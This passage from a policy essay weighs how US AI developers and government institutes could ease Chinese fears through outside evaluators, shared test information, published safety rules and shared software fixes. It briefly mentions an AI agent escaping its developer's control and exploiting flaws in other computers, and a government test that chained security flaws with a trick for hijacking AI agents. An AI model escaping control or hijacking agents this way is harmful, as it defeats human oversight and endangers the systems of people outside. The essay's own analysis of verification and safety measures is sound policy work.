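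We can only infer how much the nationality of outside testers would matter to a Chinese reader, but OpenAI has presented some of its outside testing as cooperation among allies. *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) says that AI development must happen in close collaboration with "allied governments" that have expertise in areas such as national security. CAISI, the American government's testing centre, received early access to ChatGPT Agent and later found two previously unknown security flaws in it. A Chinese reader could see that as careful testing, or as evidence that the US government learns about the flaws before anyone in China does.

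Suppose the accident official thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that an American company is careful. She expects an independent evaluator to approve 90 per cent of careful companies and 10 per cent of careless ones. She expects a compliant evaluator to approve the same share of careful companies but 60 per cent of careless ones. If she thinks the evaluator is equally likely to be independent or compliant, its approval raises her estimate that the company is careful to 72 per cent. Approval from an evaluator she knew to be independent would raise it to 90 per cent.

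Criticism would persuade her more than approval. If the same evaluator refused to approve the company, her estimate that it was careless would rise from 50 to 87 per cent. An evaluator that has often criticised American companies should therefore be more convincing when it praises one. This makes METR's right to publish without Anthropic's approval useful abroad as well as at home.

American officials would have the same difficulty with a Chinese evaluator. Bucknall and colleagues mention a think tank under China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology that published voluntary safety commitments, which several leading Chinese developers signed. If the think tank inspected DeepSeek and declared the company careful, few people in Washington would believe it.

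Evaluators from the rival country would be more convincing, but neither side is likely to admit them to a leading laboratory. Anthropic won't show its model architecture even to METR. A team from a third country might be acceptable, as might a mixed team whose members had to agree on every published sentence. Both governments would need to believe that nobody could bribe, threaten or hack the team, and the developer would have to accept the risk that the governments were wrong.

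### What government institutes could exchange

Government AI institutes could share information with one another without publishing it. Thurnherr (2025), in *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share*, sorts what the British and American institutes know by how safely they could share it with an international network of similar bodies. By default, she would share testing and risk management standards, testing software, definitions of an AI incident and lessons about running an institute. She would decide case by case about capability forecasts, detailed test methods, unfinished safety research and test results for models already on the market. By default, she would withhold test results for unreleased models, access to those models, companies' technical secrets and reports of cyberattacks on AI companies.

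China was not a founding member of the network her proposal concerns. If the institutes applied the proposal to China, they would probably withhold more items. A capability forecast could help an allied government prepare, but Beijing could also learn from it that the Americans expect a decisive advance next year.

The items Thurnherr considers safest to share are again the ones that reveal least about a particular model. Waiting partly solves this problem, because she would consider sharing the results of a pre-release test once the model is on sale. Rivals can then test the model themselves, so the results give away less but still show what the developer knew when it decided to release. However, a restricted model like Mythos Preview might never go on sale.

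### Publishing the rules instead of the results

A developer can also publish the rules it follows when a test finds something dangerous. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) says that a model with "High" capability must have sufficient safeguards before release, and that one with "Critical" capability also needs them during development. A rival can learn from these rules when OpenAI is supposed to act, but not how capable OpenAI's models have become.

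When a company publicly applies its safety rules to a model, it reveals roughly how dangerous it thinks the model is. For example, anyone who has read OpenAI's framework can infer this from hearing that a model needs the safeguards for Critical capability. A developer could avoid revealing this by applying the strictest safeguards to all its leading models, but that would slow down work on the harmless ones.

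Companies can also change such rules easily. In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy and removed its pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. The news site Semafor reported that, under the new version, Anthropic would not pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

The change revealed no test result, but it could worry both Chinese officials from the opening example. The accident official would learn that Anthropic might be least willing to stop when the race was close, including when Chinese laboratories had nearly caught up. This resembles the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, in which a leader takes less care when its lead is smaller. Her colleague would learn that Anthropic needs a lead to be cautious, which gives it a safety reason to keep China behind.

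In Anthropic's favour, the new rule may be more honest. A rival might never have believed that a company would stop while its competitors carried on, and a promise that fits the company's interests is easier to believe. Rules can also be a poor guide to what a company will do. About six weeks after removing the pledge, Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from general sale, although its policy did not require it to.

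An earlier revision was harder to notice. In 2023 Anthropic promised to define its fourth level of safety measures by the time its models reached the third. According to Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, the company released Claude Opus 4 under the third level in May 2025 without having fully kept that promise. Anthropic said it had replaced the 2023 rules in October 2024 and had since defined the capabilities that would trigger the fourth level. The main list of changes on its website did not explicitly mention the dropped promise, but a marked-up document linked from the same page did.

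A company could make its rules more convincing by promising to announce any loosening several months before it takes effect. It could break that promise too, but everyone would see it. Outsiders also need to know whether the company follows its rules in private. Infobae reports that Transluce plans to study in 2027 how OpenAI uses test results to decide whether a model is ready for release. Transluce could report whether OpenAI followed its procedure and still keep the scores private.

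### Sharing repairs instead of the model

When a model finds flaws in widely used software, the model's owner can share the fixes without sharing the model. This would have addressed part of the complaint by IDC's analysts that Glasswing left Chinese organisations exposed. They would have had less reason to fear an attack through those flaws if they had received each fix at the same time as everyone else.

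Repairs would also reduce the fear of catastrophe a little. An AI agent that escapes its developer's control needs a way into other computers, and each repaired flaw removes one. This protection works whether the agent is American or Chinese, and whether or not anyone sent it.

Chinese users can already install most public patches for foreign software. Software made in China is the harder case, and Glasswing's American members had little reason to examine it. To get patches for it, a Chinese company would have to let Anthropic search its code, which would show an American company where Chinese systems were weak. Bucknall and colleagues warn that research on defending infrastructure can expose secrets in the same way.

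Early warnings raise a different problem for the United States, because Chinese rules have required companies since September 2021 to report flaws in their products to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within two days of learning about them. An American company that privately warned a Chinese software maker would probably be warning the Chinese government too, which might use the flaw before other countries had repaired it. Releasing the repair to everyone at once avoids giving China a head start, though organisations that are slow to install it stay exposed.

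The repairs reveal something about the model that found the flaws. If a software project that normally repairs 20 serious flaws a month repairs 200, an observer can guess that someone has a much better way of finding them. Anthropic had already announced that Mythos had found thousands of flaws, so the repairs would have added little, but they would reveal much more about an unannounced model.

But a list of repairs may reveal little about how well the model can attack. CAISI's testers at first thought the flaws they had found in ChatGPT Agent were useless to attackers. They then combined the flaws with a trick for hijacking AI agents, and the resulting attack worked about half the time. Someone who saw only the repairs might have underestimated what the testers could do.

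A rival also cannot tell whether it has received every repair. Suppose a model finds 1,000 flaws and an intelligence agency keeps 20 for its own use. Chinese engineers could search the same software themselves and check whether the flaws they found were on the American list. If they found 50 of the original 1,000 at random, on average only one would be missing from the list, and they might reasonably think it was an oversight. The agency would also prefer to keep flaws that other people were unlikely to find.

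Shared repairs would therefore probably have eased China's fear of an attack through known flaws more than its wider fear of dominance, because the model could still find new flaws. But sharing repairs gives a rival some protection even if it distrusts the sender, provided its engineers can inspect the repairs before installing them.

### How the measures compare

No published experiment appears to have tested how any of these measures affects a rival's two fears. The effects in the table are therefore judgements, and the last column gives the evidence behind them.

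| Measure | Fear of catastrophe | Fear of dominance | Whom the rival must trust | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint research on verification and protocols | Little direct relief, but makes other measures easier | Little change | Few people, if the work is public | Judgement, using the ratings by Bucknall and colleagues |
| Joint research on controlling AI | Some relief | May rise, especially for the weaker side | Research partners | Judgement |
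| Outside evaluators who publish conclusions | Some relief, more if they have criticised the developer before | Little change, unless their reasons reveal capability | The evaluators and whoever chose them | Judgement, using the terms agreed in 2026 |
| Exchanges between government institutes | Little relief from standards, more from test results | Little change from standards, may rise with test results | The other government's institute | Judgement, using the categories proposed by Thurnherr |
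| Published decision rules | Slight relief, easily lost if the rules change | Little change, but may rise if caution depends on keeping a lead | The developer | Judgement, using Anthropic's revised pledge |
| Shared software repairs | Some relief | Some relief about known flaws, little about future ones | The sender, to share every repair | Judgement, using Chinese complaints about Mythos |
| Prompt incident notices | Relief about the response, but worry about the failure | Falls if the notice shows nobody ordered an attack, rises if it reveals a hidden model | The sending government | Judgement, using nuclear precedents |
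| Technical proofs of safeguards | Some relief if the test is good | Little change if the proof hides which models are dangerous | The test's designers, and chip makers if the proof uses enclaves | Engineers have tested costs and some leaks; the effect on fears is judgement |
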